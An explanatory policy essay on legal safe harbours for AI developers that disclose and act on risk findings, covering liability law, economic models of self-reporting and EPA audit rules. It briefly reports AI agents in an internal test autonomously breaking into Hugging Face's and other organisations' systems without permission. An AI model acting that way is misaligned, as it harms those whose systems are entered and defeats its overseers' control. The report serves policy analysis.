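# Safe harbour protections for AI companies that disclose risks and act on early warnings

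## What a safe harbour is and what it would protect an AI company from

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from a specified legal consequence if the company meets specified conditions. Environmental, competition, aviation and securities law all contain such rules, often because companies hold information that governments need and cannot easily get. Since 2025, American lawmakers have proposed versions for artificial intelligence. An AI developer would gain some protection from penalties or lawsuits in return for disclosing what it knows about the risks of its systems and, under some proposals, dealing with them.

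Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) has been selling access to a model for three months. Its safety staff run a new test and find that the model can break into a common type of control software for water plants, an ability that earlier tests missed. As far as anyone knows, no attacker has used it yet. The staff write a memo, and when it reaches the company's lawyers, they ask what will happen if the company tells anyone. The regulator would want to know, and so would the water utilities and the rival developers, whose models may have the same ability. But telling them means handing over a document that shows what the company knew and when.

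The memo is an early warning, meaning evidence of a danger that appears before serious harm. It may also be wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure such results mean much outside the test setting. Developers will probably face more memos like this one. NPR reported that six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House document in September 2026 that includes a pledge to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

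### What the company may face

A regulator can fine an AI company only for breaching a duty, such as by filing a report late or failing to honour a published safety statement. A dangerous capability is not in itself a violation. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law by releasing a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) put the potential exposure at millions of dollars. A government can also force a product off the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export control order that led the company to switch off two models for every customer.

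A lawsuit could cost much more than a fine. Negligence is failure to take reasonable care, and *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American law already requires developers to take such care toward everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. A negligence claim needs an injury, so the developer is not liable for negligence when its staff write the memo. But if a criminal used the model six months later to shut down a water plant, residents who fell ill could sue. They would have to show that the developer's carelessness caused their loss and that the misuse was foreseeable, because courts tend to excuse a defendant for what a third party unforeseeably does. The memo would be strong evidence of foreseeability, but the residents could still lose, because tracing an attack to one model can be hard and some courts have shielded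 manufacturers, including gun makers, even from claims over foreseeable misuse.

Product liability, the law on defective products, depends less on carelessness in many states. It is unclear whether it covers AI models. As of May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is a "product", and the most common answer was that it is not, unless a manufacturer had built it into a physical object. Courts can also impose strict liability, which requires no fault, for abnormally dangerous activities, but they are reluctant to add to the list. Developers' liability may grow, which would make a safe harbour more valuable to them. Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that draft House legislation would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers.

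A court can also award punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. They generally require something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a serious risk. If the developer had read the memo and kept selling the model unchanged, the residents could argue that it was reckless.

The residents would get the memo through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to produce relevant documents. The company could therefore have to hand over the memo even if it had stayed silent, though silence makes it less likely that anyone sues or knows what to ask for.

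A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how these risks combine. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that five days later OpenAI revealed that agents built on its own models had done it during an internal test. In late September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI. It wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to make the company change its development practices, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. A central allegation is that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face,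 Suit Says* reported. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

OpenAI's disclosure may have only partly prompted the suit. Hugging Face had gone public first, and investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. Still, the lawyers holding the water-plant memo would notice that the complaint's figure of roughly 700 agents also appears in reports on the incident by Redwood Research and METR, another organisation that evaluates AI systems.

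Disclosure also carries legal risk. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, warns that a company whose AI disclosures differ from what it tells investors or customers may face claims under AI statutes and, separately, under securities, fraud or consumer law. Some losses have little to do with the courts. A full account of the test may reveal trade secrets, such as how staff drew the ability out of the model, and customers may leave.

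A law can remove some of this exposure. A legislature can waive a fine that it created, limit claims under its own law, restrict what plaintiffs may demand in discovery and order an agency to keep a report secret. A state legislature cannot override federal securities law, and neither a state nor Congress can bind courts abroad. No statute can stop customers from leaving when they hear that a model is dangerous. Lawmakers could also restrict the power to take a model off the market. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill from Anthropic would give this power only to the Department of Commerce, which would have to ask a federal judge. Restricting that power as a reward for disclosure would be odd, since the reason to want the water-plant memo is that somebody may need to stop the model from being sold.

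### The forms of protection, from weakest to strongest

The weakest protection a law can offer is a rule that a company does not admit fault or a violation by filing a report, though others may still use the facts in it. A confidentiality rule bars the agency that receives the report from releasing it. An evidentiary privilege goes further and keeps a document or statement from being demanded or used in court. It usually covers the report but not the underlying facts, which a plaintiff can still prove by other means.

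Leniency reduces or waives the penalty for a company that reports its own violation, but it binds only the authority that grants it.

The remaining forms change the outcome of a lawsuit. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court accepts that the developer took reasonable care unless the other side disproves it. An affirmative defence, if the defendant proves it, defeats a claim. Immunity bars a claim or penalty altogether.

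The table shows how each form would apply to the water-plant case if the developer reported the memo to a regulator, the regulator also found a violation, and an attacker later used the model.

| Form of protection | The regulator's fine | The residents' lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of no admission | Stands, but the regulator cannot treat the filing as a confession | Residents can still use the report to show what the developer knew |
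| Confidentiality | Stands | Residents cannot get the report from the agency, but can demand it from the developer in discovery |
| Evidentiary privilege | Stands, unless the privilege also binds the regulator | Residents cannot demand or use the report; they can still look for the same facts elsewhere |
| Reduced penalty | Shrinks or disappears | No change |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Usually no change | Residents must prove that the developer was careless in spite of the presumption |
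| Affirmative defence | No change, unless the defence covers penalties | The claim fails if the developer proves that it met the conditions |
| Immunity | Disappears, if the immunity covers penalties | The claim fails even if the developer was careless, provided that it met any conditions |

The order is approximate. A company that fears the regulator most may value leniency more than a privilege, although leniency does not protect it from the residents' claims. A presumption can also suit a developer better than a defence, because the residents have to disprove it. A developer with poor records may be unable to prove a defence that it deserves.

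Without a new statute, complying with regulation does not create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues stress that compliance is only evidence of such care. One modest change they suggest is a statute specifying that investigating and documenting a risk is evidence that the developer was not negligent. A court would weigh that evidence along with everything else.

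A law can attach conditions to immunity. The federal RISE Act, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would make developers "immune from civil liability for errors" of certain AI products on conditions that include publishing technical information. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes the exchange as "transparency as the price of limited liability". Illinois bill SB 3444 covers much larger disasters, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Under a recklessness condition like that one, the water-plant developer could lose its protection if it read the memo and did nothing. The company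 could also end up handing over documents again, because the court may have to allow some discovery if the residents dispute whether it met the conditions.

Unconditional immunity protects a developer that hid a risk as fully as one that reported it. It therefore gives developers no incentive to disclose, and is not a safe harbour in the sense used here. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare it with Section 230, the American statute that broadly protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and consider such broad protection ill-advised for frontier AI. They are also wary of conditional immunity, because a company that can't be sued once it meets a list of requirements has less reason to exceed them. This is a serious drawback while safety practices are still changing quickly.

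### Protections for researchers and employees

In AI policy, "safe harbour" is better known as a protection for outside researchers who test AI companies' released systems than as a protection for the companies themselves. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to protect these researchers. The companies' terms of service prohibited much of this testing, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and the paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Researchers also feared being sued under American anti-hacking and copyright law.

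In the legal half of the proposal, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. Those rules might require a researcher to report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for a period, usually 90 days. The promise would cover only civil suits, since a company cannot waive criminal law. In the technical half, the company would promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account, and to offer an appeal when it did. Longpre and colleagues insisted that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith.

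In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused a related exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The following March, Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, found that independent evaluators still lacked legal protection. The protection that exists now is voluntary. HackerOne (2026), a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes, offers a framework whose adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith testing of their own AI systems.

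In that scheme, the developer protects people who may embarrass it. A safe harbour for the developer itself has to come from the state, because the threats come from regulators and injured people, who have promised the developer nothing. Safe harbours for developers have also had less support. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) consulted on AI accountability, few commenters discussed safe harbours. According to NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a number of them favoured protecting researchers and perhaps some auditors, while some doubted that AI companies should be protected from liability for harm. The agency left open whether disclosing an incident should earn a company any protection from liability.

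Whistleblower protection also differs from a safe harbour. It protects an employee who reports the memo from retaliation by the employer, and it typically places a duty on the company. Baker Botts notes, for example, that Anthropic's draft bill would require covered developers to protect whistleblowers. If an engineer sends the memo to the regulator against the lawyers' wishes, whistleblower law protects the engineer, but the company earns no protection because it did not disclose the memo itself.

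### What a rule can reward

A safe harbour can reward a company for looking for risks, disclosing them or acting on them. The distinction matters because a company can do any one of these without the others.

After the Hugging Face breach became public, Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations on 23 July, searched its past test runs for similar break-ins and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, according to *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (Mercer, 2026). Some of those organisations had not known that anything had happened. No law required the search, Mercer adds, and a developer that never searches has nothing to report. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, noted in July that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not show that they had had no such incidents. Google later disclosed one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit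 over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

If a safe harbour protects companies only for investigating risks, a company may write a thorough memo and then do nothing with it. If it protects them only for acting on risks, a developer may quietly fix its own model while rivals go on selling models with the same ability. A rule that protects disclosure alone would let a company qualify without fixing the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts an August 2026 report in which Anthropic revealed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. Under a disclosure-only rule, such a report would earn the same protection whether or not the company had turned the filters back on.

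Whether a developer acts on a risk also affects how its written records can be used in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency lowers the liability of responsible developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of creating evidence for plaintiffs may stop companies from investigating or documenting risks. Both can be right about the water-plant memo. It is evidence of care if the developer restricted the model within days, but if the developer changed nothing, the residents' lawyers will use the memo against it at trial.

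## Establishing why a company may prefer not to look, tell or act

The water-plant memo exists only because the developer's staff ran a new test. A developer that expects regulators and plaintiffs to use its findings against it could skip the next test, which is easier than hiding a memo. Since the early 1990s, economists who study law have worked out when a company would gain from not testing, from keeping quiet about a danger, or from leaving the danger in place. Someone drafting a safe harbour needs their results, because a protection that changes one of these decisions may not change the others.

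The economists assume that a company chooses the course with the lowest expected cost. Real companies decide less systematically, and some of their staff would report a danger regardless of the consequences. But penalties and lawsuits are the part of the decision that a statute can change.

### Fixing a danger and reporting it

Suppose a company knows of a hazard that will do $20 million of harm if left alone and would cost $8 million to fix. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would fix the hazard. But if the injured people could trace their losses to the company only 30% of the time, it would expect to pay $6 million, which is less than the cost of the fix, so it would leave the hazard alone. The usual remedy is to raise the penalty as the chance of detection falls, an idea that *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) traces to the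 economist Gary Becker. If the company had to pay a penalty of about $67 million 30% of the time, it would expect to pay $20 million, and the fix would be worthwhile again.

Kaplow and Shavell added the choice to confess. In their model, a regulator checks each party with probability p and charges a fine, F, if it finds a violation. A company that stays silent pays F with probability p and otherwise pays nothing, so silence costs it p × F on average. A company that reports itself pays a reduced fine, r, for certain. It therefore reports if

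r < p × F.

If the regulator detects 20% of violations and the full fine is $10 million, a company that stays silent can expect to pay $2 million on average. Halving the fine for companies that report themselves would not be enough, because they would then pay a certain $5 million. The discount has to exceed 80%, and it has to grow as detection becomes less likely. Kaplow and Shavell observed that real discounts for confessing are often modest even where violators have a good chance of escaping.

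A reduced fine just under the threshold hardly weakens deterrence. Without the discount, a company would break the rule only if it stood to gain more than $2 million. If self-reporters pay $1.9 million, the only additional violations are those that would gain a company between $1.9 million and $2 million. The regulator also saves the money it would have spent finding the companies that confess. A full waiver would bring in the same reports, but a company could then break the rule, confess and keep the gain. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that an early report can also limit the harm, as with a toxic spill. This may be the main benefit of self-reporting for AI.

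The formula leaves out lawsuits, which matter a great deal to an AI developer. In the model, a self-reporting company pays only the reduced fine, but a developer may also have to pay damages, which leniency does not reduce. If reporting raises the developer's expected damages by $3 million, it costs more than silence, which costs $2 million, even if the regulator waives the fine.

The formula also applies only when there is a violation. The water-plant developer had broken no rule when its staff wrote the memo, so F was zero and the regulator had no fine to discount. A legislature can change this by making it an offence not to report. Kaplow and Shavell cite CERCLA, the American statute on hazardous substances, under which failing to report a release can lead to fines or imprisonment, separate from any penalty for the release itself.

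Even where there is a fine to discount, no single discount suits every company. A developer that puts its chance of detection at 5% rather than 20% would report only for a fine below $0.5 million. A discount large enough to persuade it to report would also weaken deterrence for everyone else. In *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, Feess and Walzl modelled offenders who learn privately, after the offence, how likely the authorities are to catch them. When those chances are spread evenly over a range, the best discount gets smaller as the range widens. A well-designed leniency rule may therefore leave some of the best-hidden violations unreported.

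### Deciding whether to look

Kaplow and Shavell's companies know what they have done. A developer often doesn't know what its model can do until it runs a test.

Suppose, as an invented case, that a model has a 10% chance of containing a hazard that will do $20 million of harm if nobody fixes it. A test that would reveal the hazard costs $1 million, and the fix costs $8 million. Society should slightly prefer to run the test, because the expected harm without it is $2 million, while the expected cost with it is $1.8 million (the price of the test plus a 10% chance of paying for the fix).

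The company's calculation depends on how much it would have to pay if it did not know about the hazard. The table assumes that a company that finds the hazard and ignores it must pay for all the harm, so it always fixes what it finds.

| What the company would have to pay | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million for a hazard that it did not know about | 10% × $5m = $0.5m | $1m + 10% × $8m = $1.8m | No test |
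| $20 million for a hazard that it did not know about | 10% × $20m = $2m | $1m + 10% × $8m = $1.8m | Test |
| $20 million as above, plus $30 million for past harm that comes to light only if the company tests and discloses | 10% × $20m = $2m | $1m + 10% × ($8m + $30m) = $4.8m | No test |
| The same, but with immunity for the past harm | 10% × $20m = $2m | $1m + 10% × $8m = $1.8m | Test |

When ignorance costs only $5 million, no legal protection can make the test financially worthwhile, because the test alone costs $1 million, twice what the company expects to lose by not looking. Even if a legislature made the company immune from every claim arising from its findings, the company would still save money by not testing.

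In the third row, the model has already hurt people who have not traced their losses to it. The company would test if only future harm were at stake, but a test could also reveal its liability for past harm. Past exposure is $30 million in this row, but any amount above $2 million would deter the company from testing, because testing otherwise saves it only $0.2 million and has a 10% chance of finding the hazard.

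Immunity for past harm gives the company a reason to test again, but the people already hurt lose their claims. In this example they would have collected nothing anyway, since without immunity the company would not have tested and they would never have learned what happened. But a statute cannot single out such companies, so it would also protect developers that would have tested without immunity, and their victims would lose money they could have recovered. A legislature could instead raise the cost to the company of an undiscovered hazard. The company would test without immunity if that cost were more than $48 million.

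The immunity in the last row works only because the company would still owe $20 million for a hazard it failed to find. If the legislature removed that liability too, the company would lose nothing by not testing, so it would stop testing. A safe harbour therefore encourages testing only if companies would otherwise face real liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made a related objection to proposals that would protect AI companies from lawsuits in return for transparency and outside evaluation. Like van der Merwe and colleagues, they feared that protected companies would do little beyond what the law requires, and they called such a trade historically unusual.

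The past-harm case also shows how a duty to disclose can discourage testing. If the developer could fix the hazard without reporting it, its past harm would stay hidden, testing would cost $1.8 million and the developer would test. A duty to report every hazard raises the cost to $4.8 million, and the developer does not test. But if disclosure is left to the developer, past victims and rival developers never hear of the hazard. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) compares the two regimes. A legislature can avoid the trade-off between them by requiring the test as well as the report, if it can describe the test in advance.

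### How the law can make ignorance pay

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) found that strict liability, under which ignorance is no defence, leads companies to learn as much about risks as society would want, as summarised in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. This is because the company faces the same costs as society and so makes the same choice, as the table's second row shows.

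In Shavell's analysis of negligence, an ignorant company may escape liability if the court asks only whether it took sensible precautions against the dangers it knew about, but ignorance is a poor defence if the court also asks whether the company should have investigated. In another 1992 paper, Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can give people too much reason to gather information, because anyone who meets the standard of care avoids liability altogether.

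Shavell assumed that investigating a risk does not make a lawsuit or a fine more likely. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) dropped that assumption. An internal audit creates documents that inspectors can find and employees can leak, so a company that audits itself is more likely to be caught for any violation it leaves unfixed.

This change is enough to undo Shavell's result. Suppose that the regulator detects an unfixed hazard 30% of the time if the company has investigated and 15% of the time if it hasn't, the rates in one of Pfaff and Sanchirico's illustrations. To give an informed company the right incentive to fix a $20 million hazard, the regulator needs a fine of about $67 million, which costs that company $20 million on average. A company that never looked faces the same fine half as often, so an undiscovered hazard costs it $10 million on average. In the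 invented case above, not testing would then cost $1 million and testing $1.8 million, so the company doesn't test, although society would gain if it did.

An audit may also turn up problems that cost more to fix than the harm they do. Society is better off leaving these unfixed, but under strict liability a company that has documented them will pay for them more often. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that a negligence rule removes this extra cost of looking, because a company owes nothing for a problem that was not worth fixing. Companies still look too little, because ignorance still halves the expected fine for problems worth fixing.

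Pfaff and Sanchirico's ideal solution is to penalise a company more if it had not looked for hazards. In their example, a company caught with an unfixed hazard would pay about $133 million if it had not looked and $67 million if it had. The expected penalty would be $20 million either way, so the company would gain nothing by not knowing. But a regulator can rarely see how hard a company looked. They therefore propose judging the company's effort by things the regulator can observe.

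One of these is disclosure. The regulator would charge $20 million for a hazard that the company reported and $133 million for one that it did not. A company that had found a hazard would expect to pay $40 million if it stayed silent, so it would report the hazard or, more cheaply, fix it. A company that reports a hazard but leaves it in place still pays for the full harm, so this is far from immunity. The scheme also depends on truthful reports. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that companies might confess to minor problems to draw attention away from serious ones.

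A regulator could also base the fine on how it caught the company. Pfaff and Sanchirico suppose that an incriminating document turns up in 70% of cases where the company caught had investigated, but in only 20% of cases where it had not. The regulator could then set a low fine when it finds such a document and a very high one when it does not. For the two kinds of company to expect to pay the same, the fines must be one and a third times the harm with a document and eight times the harm without one. (The paper prints the lower figure as one-third, which would not make the expected payments equal.) Under such a rule, a memo showing that an AI developer had studied the danger would reduce what it owed, whereas today the memo is the plaintiffs' best evidence. Developers might start writing memos for show, so a regulator would have to judge whether the work behind them was real.

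The remaining proposal, which Pfaff and Sanchirico call inverse negligence, adds a penalty for any hazard that the company would have fixed if it had looked. For a hazard that does $20 million of harm, the penalty would apply if the fix costs $8 million but not if it costs $25 million. The regulator would need to know roughly what each fix costs. That may be harder for a new AI model than for a leaking valve, because developers themselves are still learning which safeguards work.

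Inverse negligence addresses wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of knowledge that would create a duty or liability. Pfaff and Sanchirico contrast inverse negligence with the usual approach of criminal law, which punishes a company more severely if it knew about a harm and left it alone. There are good moral reasons for that approach, but it gives companies a reason to avoid finding out. Punitive damages for recklessness have a similar effect. A developer could avoid knowledge without banning testing. For example, it could choose a narrow test, stop when the early results looked bad or ask staff to report by telephone. An outsider would struggle to distinguish any of these from ordinary haste.

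Knowledge can also get stuck inside a company. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe a 1997 study by Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman of how to induce a company to monitor employees whose activities may cause environmental harm. By their account, the study examines legal duties and self-reporting, and lists the practical difficulties of tying fines directly to how well the company investigated. Arlen had earlier proposed fines for corporate crime that depended on the employer's monitoring effort. This matters for a safe harbour because the people who find a dangerous ability may not be the people who decide whether to keep selling the model. If only executives value the protection, it may not change what engineers are willing to write down.

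### Whether fear of liability has suppressed testing

Environmental lawyers often cite the Coors Brewing Company as an example of the problem. During a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, Coors discovered that spilled beer was releasing harmful and illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. It disclosed the finding, and the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the department would never have known of the violations without the company's investigation.

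The Coors case shows that a company can suffer for looking, but one case cannot show how many others decided not to look. On that question, Pfaff and Sanchirico rely mostly on articles about environmental auditing from the 1980s and 1990s, which warned that an audit could become a "prosecutorial road map". Companies that want legal protection have a reason to make this argument, but it has some statistical support. Guerrero and Innes, who studied American industries from 1989 to 2003, found that state laws giving audits an evidentiary privilege or limited immunity tended to reduce pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

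Van der Merwe and colleagues apply the argument to AI, but as a danger that might arise. They give no example of a developer that followed legal advice to drop a test or soften a memo. The lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence that developers suppress early warnings, because Hugging Face had already made the incident public.

Anthropic's voluntary search of its past test runs is evidence against the idea that legal fear always stops companies from looking for problems. But the search began after the Hugging Face breach became public, when outsiders had more reason to look for similar break-ins. The probability of detection, p in Kaplow and Shavell's formula, had therefore risen, which makes reporting more attractive even to a company that cares only about money. So the episode can't show whether Anthropic acted out of candour or self-interest.

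Direct evidence will be hard to find, partly because a test that nobody ran leaves few traces and lawyers' advice to their clients is usually confidential. A developer may also skip a test because it is racing a competitor, short of staff or convinced that its model is safe. The most useful evidence would be an internal message in which lawyers told staff not to run a particular test or write up a result. Failing that, researchers could check whether developers in one state tested or reported more after the state changed its law, as Guerrero and Innes did for pollution. That comparison would be difficult because there are few frontier developers and most operate in many states at once.

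Lawmakers could also ask the developers. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that a regulator should make companies back up their complaints with statistics on how investigation raises their risk of detection. They expect fairly honest answers, because each company would know that it was only one of many data points. That reasoning is weaker for frontier AI, where a handful of companies would supply all the answers and each would benefit from the resulting rule. A legislature could reduce the problem by asking for details, such as which tests the developer had considered and abandoned, who decided to abandon them and what reason they gave at the time.

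### Whether existing pressures are enough

A developer that investigates and keeps good records may already be safer in court than one that does not. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research by Decker and Rauhut on the nuclear industry, which found that thorough records of how a company governs its risks can significantly reduce its liability. That research was based partly on work with judges, lawyers and insurers. If the same holds for AI, a careful developer needs less protection than the economic models suggest.

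Ignorance may also be a weaker defence than companies hope. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. A court could apply the same reasoning to a $1 million test. That would move the developer from the first row of the table, where ignorance costs little, to the second, where the developer tests without a safe harbour.

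How often that would happen depends on whether injured people can trace their losses to a particular model. Weil and Arnold think it will generally be feasible to attribute harm to the AI system that caused it and hold its developer accountable. Van der Merwe and colleagues are more doubtful. In their example, a criminal uses AI to steal a woman's bank login, and she may never find out that AI was involved, let alone whose AI it was. If they are right, a developer that doesn't look for risks will often pay little for the harm that results, and a safe harbour that protects only disclosure will not make it look. Even a plaintiff who can trace the harm cannot collect more than the company is worth, so a developer bankrupted by a disaster pays for only part of the harm. This weakens the incentive to test for the dangers that worry governments most.

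The effect of liability also depends on the company's own estimate of the risk. In the invented case, a company facing the full $20 million would test only if it put the chance of a hazard above about 8%. An executive who believed the chance was 4% would expect to lose $0.8 million by not testing and $1.32 million by testing, and so would not test. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that the developers most eager to release models will be those that judge their own models safest, even if that judgement is irrational. No safe harbour corrects that mistake, because the company doesn't think it has anything to disclose.

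Insurance can encourage developers to look for risks, since an insurer can demand tests and charge careless developers more, but it can also discourage them. Bajtelsmit and Thistle modelled people who dislike risk and do not know whether their activity is dangerous or fairly safe. Finding out is a gamble, because those who learn that their activity is dangerous face higher costs. People in the model still choose to find out when they have no insurance, but with insurance they may prefer to stay ignorant, even when the information is free, because the policy covers both possibilities. The model assumes full coverage at a fair price, which no insurer is likely to offer against an AI catastrophe, and Bajtelsmit and Thistle point out that insurers can raise premiums after a bad year. Still, they cite research that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside company directors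 had to pay liability costs with their own money.

As of May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues could not tell from public information whether frontier developers carried any liability insurance. Weil and Arnold add that insurance does little if the law removes the underlying liability. A company that cannot be sued for a harm has no reason to insure against it, and if a legislature required a policy anyway, the premium would no longer reflect the risk.

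Reputation gives developers another reason to be open. A company caught hiding a danger may lose the trust of customers and staff, though one that reveals a danger may lose customers too. Weil and Arnold draw a discouraging lesson from climate change, where decades of reasonably clear public science did not align fossil fuel companies' incentives with the public interest. The comparison is imperfect because the harm comes from burning the fuel those companies sell, while an AI developer can often restrict one dangerous ability and keep selling the rest of its model. Reputation probably encourages disclosure most when outsiders would eventually discover the danger anyway.

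Lawmakers could order developers to test instead of relying on these pressures. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate and document risks, and replacing negligence with strict liability for certain kinds of risk so that companies no longer benefit from not knowing. A duty to test would probably do more than a safe harbour for dangers that regulators already understand. It would help less in a case like the water-plant memo, which came from a new test that found an ability earlier tests had missed. A statute could have required the earlier tests, but it could have required the new one only if its drafters had thought of it before the developer's staff did.

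## Reducing penalties for violations a company reports itself

A regulator can offer leniency without anyone else's consent, because it gives up only a penalty it could have imposed itself. American agencies have done this for decades, and researchers have studied which companies come forward and how they behave afterwards. The best-known programmes deal with price-fixing and pollution. In price-fixing, the other companies involved also know about the violation, but a company that reports its own pollution often discloses something nobody outside it knows. The same is usually true of a frontier developer that discloses a worrying test result.

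### The EPA's nine conditions

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995. The revised version, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), divides a civil penalty into two parts. One recovers what the company gained by breaking the rule, such as the money it saved by installing a filter two years late. The other, called the "gravity-based" penalty, is punishment. A company that meets nine conditions owes no gravity-based penalty. If it meets all of them except the first, the EPA reduces that penalty by 75%.

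The EPA can still collect the economic gain in either case, though it may waive an insignificant amount. It likens a company that complies late to a taxpayer who pays late and expects to owe interest. It also wants to stop companies that break the law from undercutting those that obey it.

The first condition is systematic discovery. The company must have found the violation through a documented, periodic and objective environmental audit or through a compliance management system. That system needs named people in charge, regular monitoring, incentives for managers and a way for employees to report violations without fear of retaliation. A company that finds a violation by chance can still get the 75% reduction, so systematic discovery in effect saves it the remaining quarter of the punitive penalty.

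The company must also discover the violation voluntarily. A factory gets no penalty reduction for a violation it finds through a smokestack monitor that its permit requires. But if it finds a violation on its own initiative, it can qualify even if the law then requires it to report what it found. This condition would cause a problem in an AI law, because each test the legislature made compulsory would remove more findings from the safe harbour. The water-plant developer would meet the condition, since nobody had ordered it to run the new test.

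The company has 21 days to disclose the violation in writing, or less if another law sets a shorter limit. The period starts when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred. A basis is objectively reasonable if a prudent person with the same information would have believed the same. The EPA advises companies in doubt to disclose and let the authorities decide. Under a rule like this, the water-plant developer's disclosure period would start when the tester saw the result, perhaps weeks before the memo reached a lawyer.

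The company also has to report the violation before the agency would have learned of it another way. It normally loses its claim to leniency if the agency has already started an inspection or investigation, or was about to find the violation anyway. The same happens if a citizens' group has given notice of a lawsuit, a third party has complained or an employee has reported the violation as a whistleblower. The agency makes some allowance for a company that did not know it was under civil investigation. It can also grant leniency for violations at a company's other sites when only one site is under investigation.

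The company must correct the violation within 60 days of discovering it, certify in writing that it has done so and remedy any harm. If it needs longer, it must tell the EPA before the 60 days end. The EPA can demand a faster correction where public health requires one. The company must also agree in writing to take steps to prevent a recurrence.

A company does not qualify if the same or a closely related violation occurred at the same site within the past three years, or was part of a pattern across its sites within the past five. Earlier violations count even if the company received leniency for them, so it cannot get leniency for the same violation every year. Breaches of a court order or settlement do not qualify either, because companies would have little reason to comply with a settlement they could break without penalty. Finally, the company must cooperate by giving the EPA the information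 it needs to judge the case and by not hiding or destroying evidence.

The remaining exclusion would cause the most trouble in an AI law. The policy does not cover a violation that caused serious actual harm or "may have presented an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. Suppose the water-plant developer had also broken a testing rule. Its model might well present such an endangerment, and the developer would have to decide whether to report without knowing how the regulator would read those words. Developers with the most alarming results would have the least assurance of leniency. By 2000 the EPA had never used the exclusion to refuse anyone. Perhaps it read the words narrowly, or perhaps companies with dangerous violations did not come forward.

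The policy also offers some protection from criminal charges. If a company meets the last eight conditions, the EPA will generally not recommend prosecuting it, unless senior managers knowingly took part in the violation or were wilfully blind to it. The agency may still recommend charges against individuals, and the Justice Department makes its own decision about whether to prosecute. The EPA also promises not to routinely ask for audit reports, but it may request them when it has independent evidence of a violation.

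All of this is guidance, so the EPA can depart from it in a particular case or revise it without public notice, and no company can enforce it in court. Some companies asked for a binding regulation, but the agency replied that guidance was working well and was much easier to amend. An AI regulator would value that flexibility too, but a developer about to hand over evidence against itself would probably prefer protection it could enforce.

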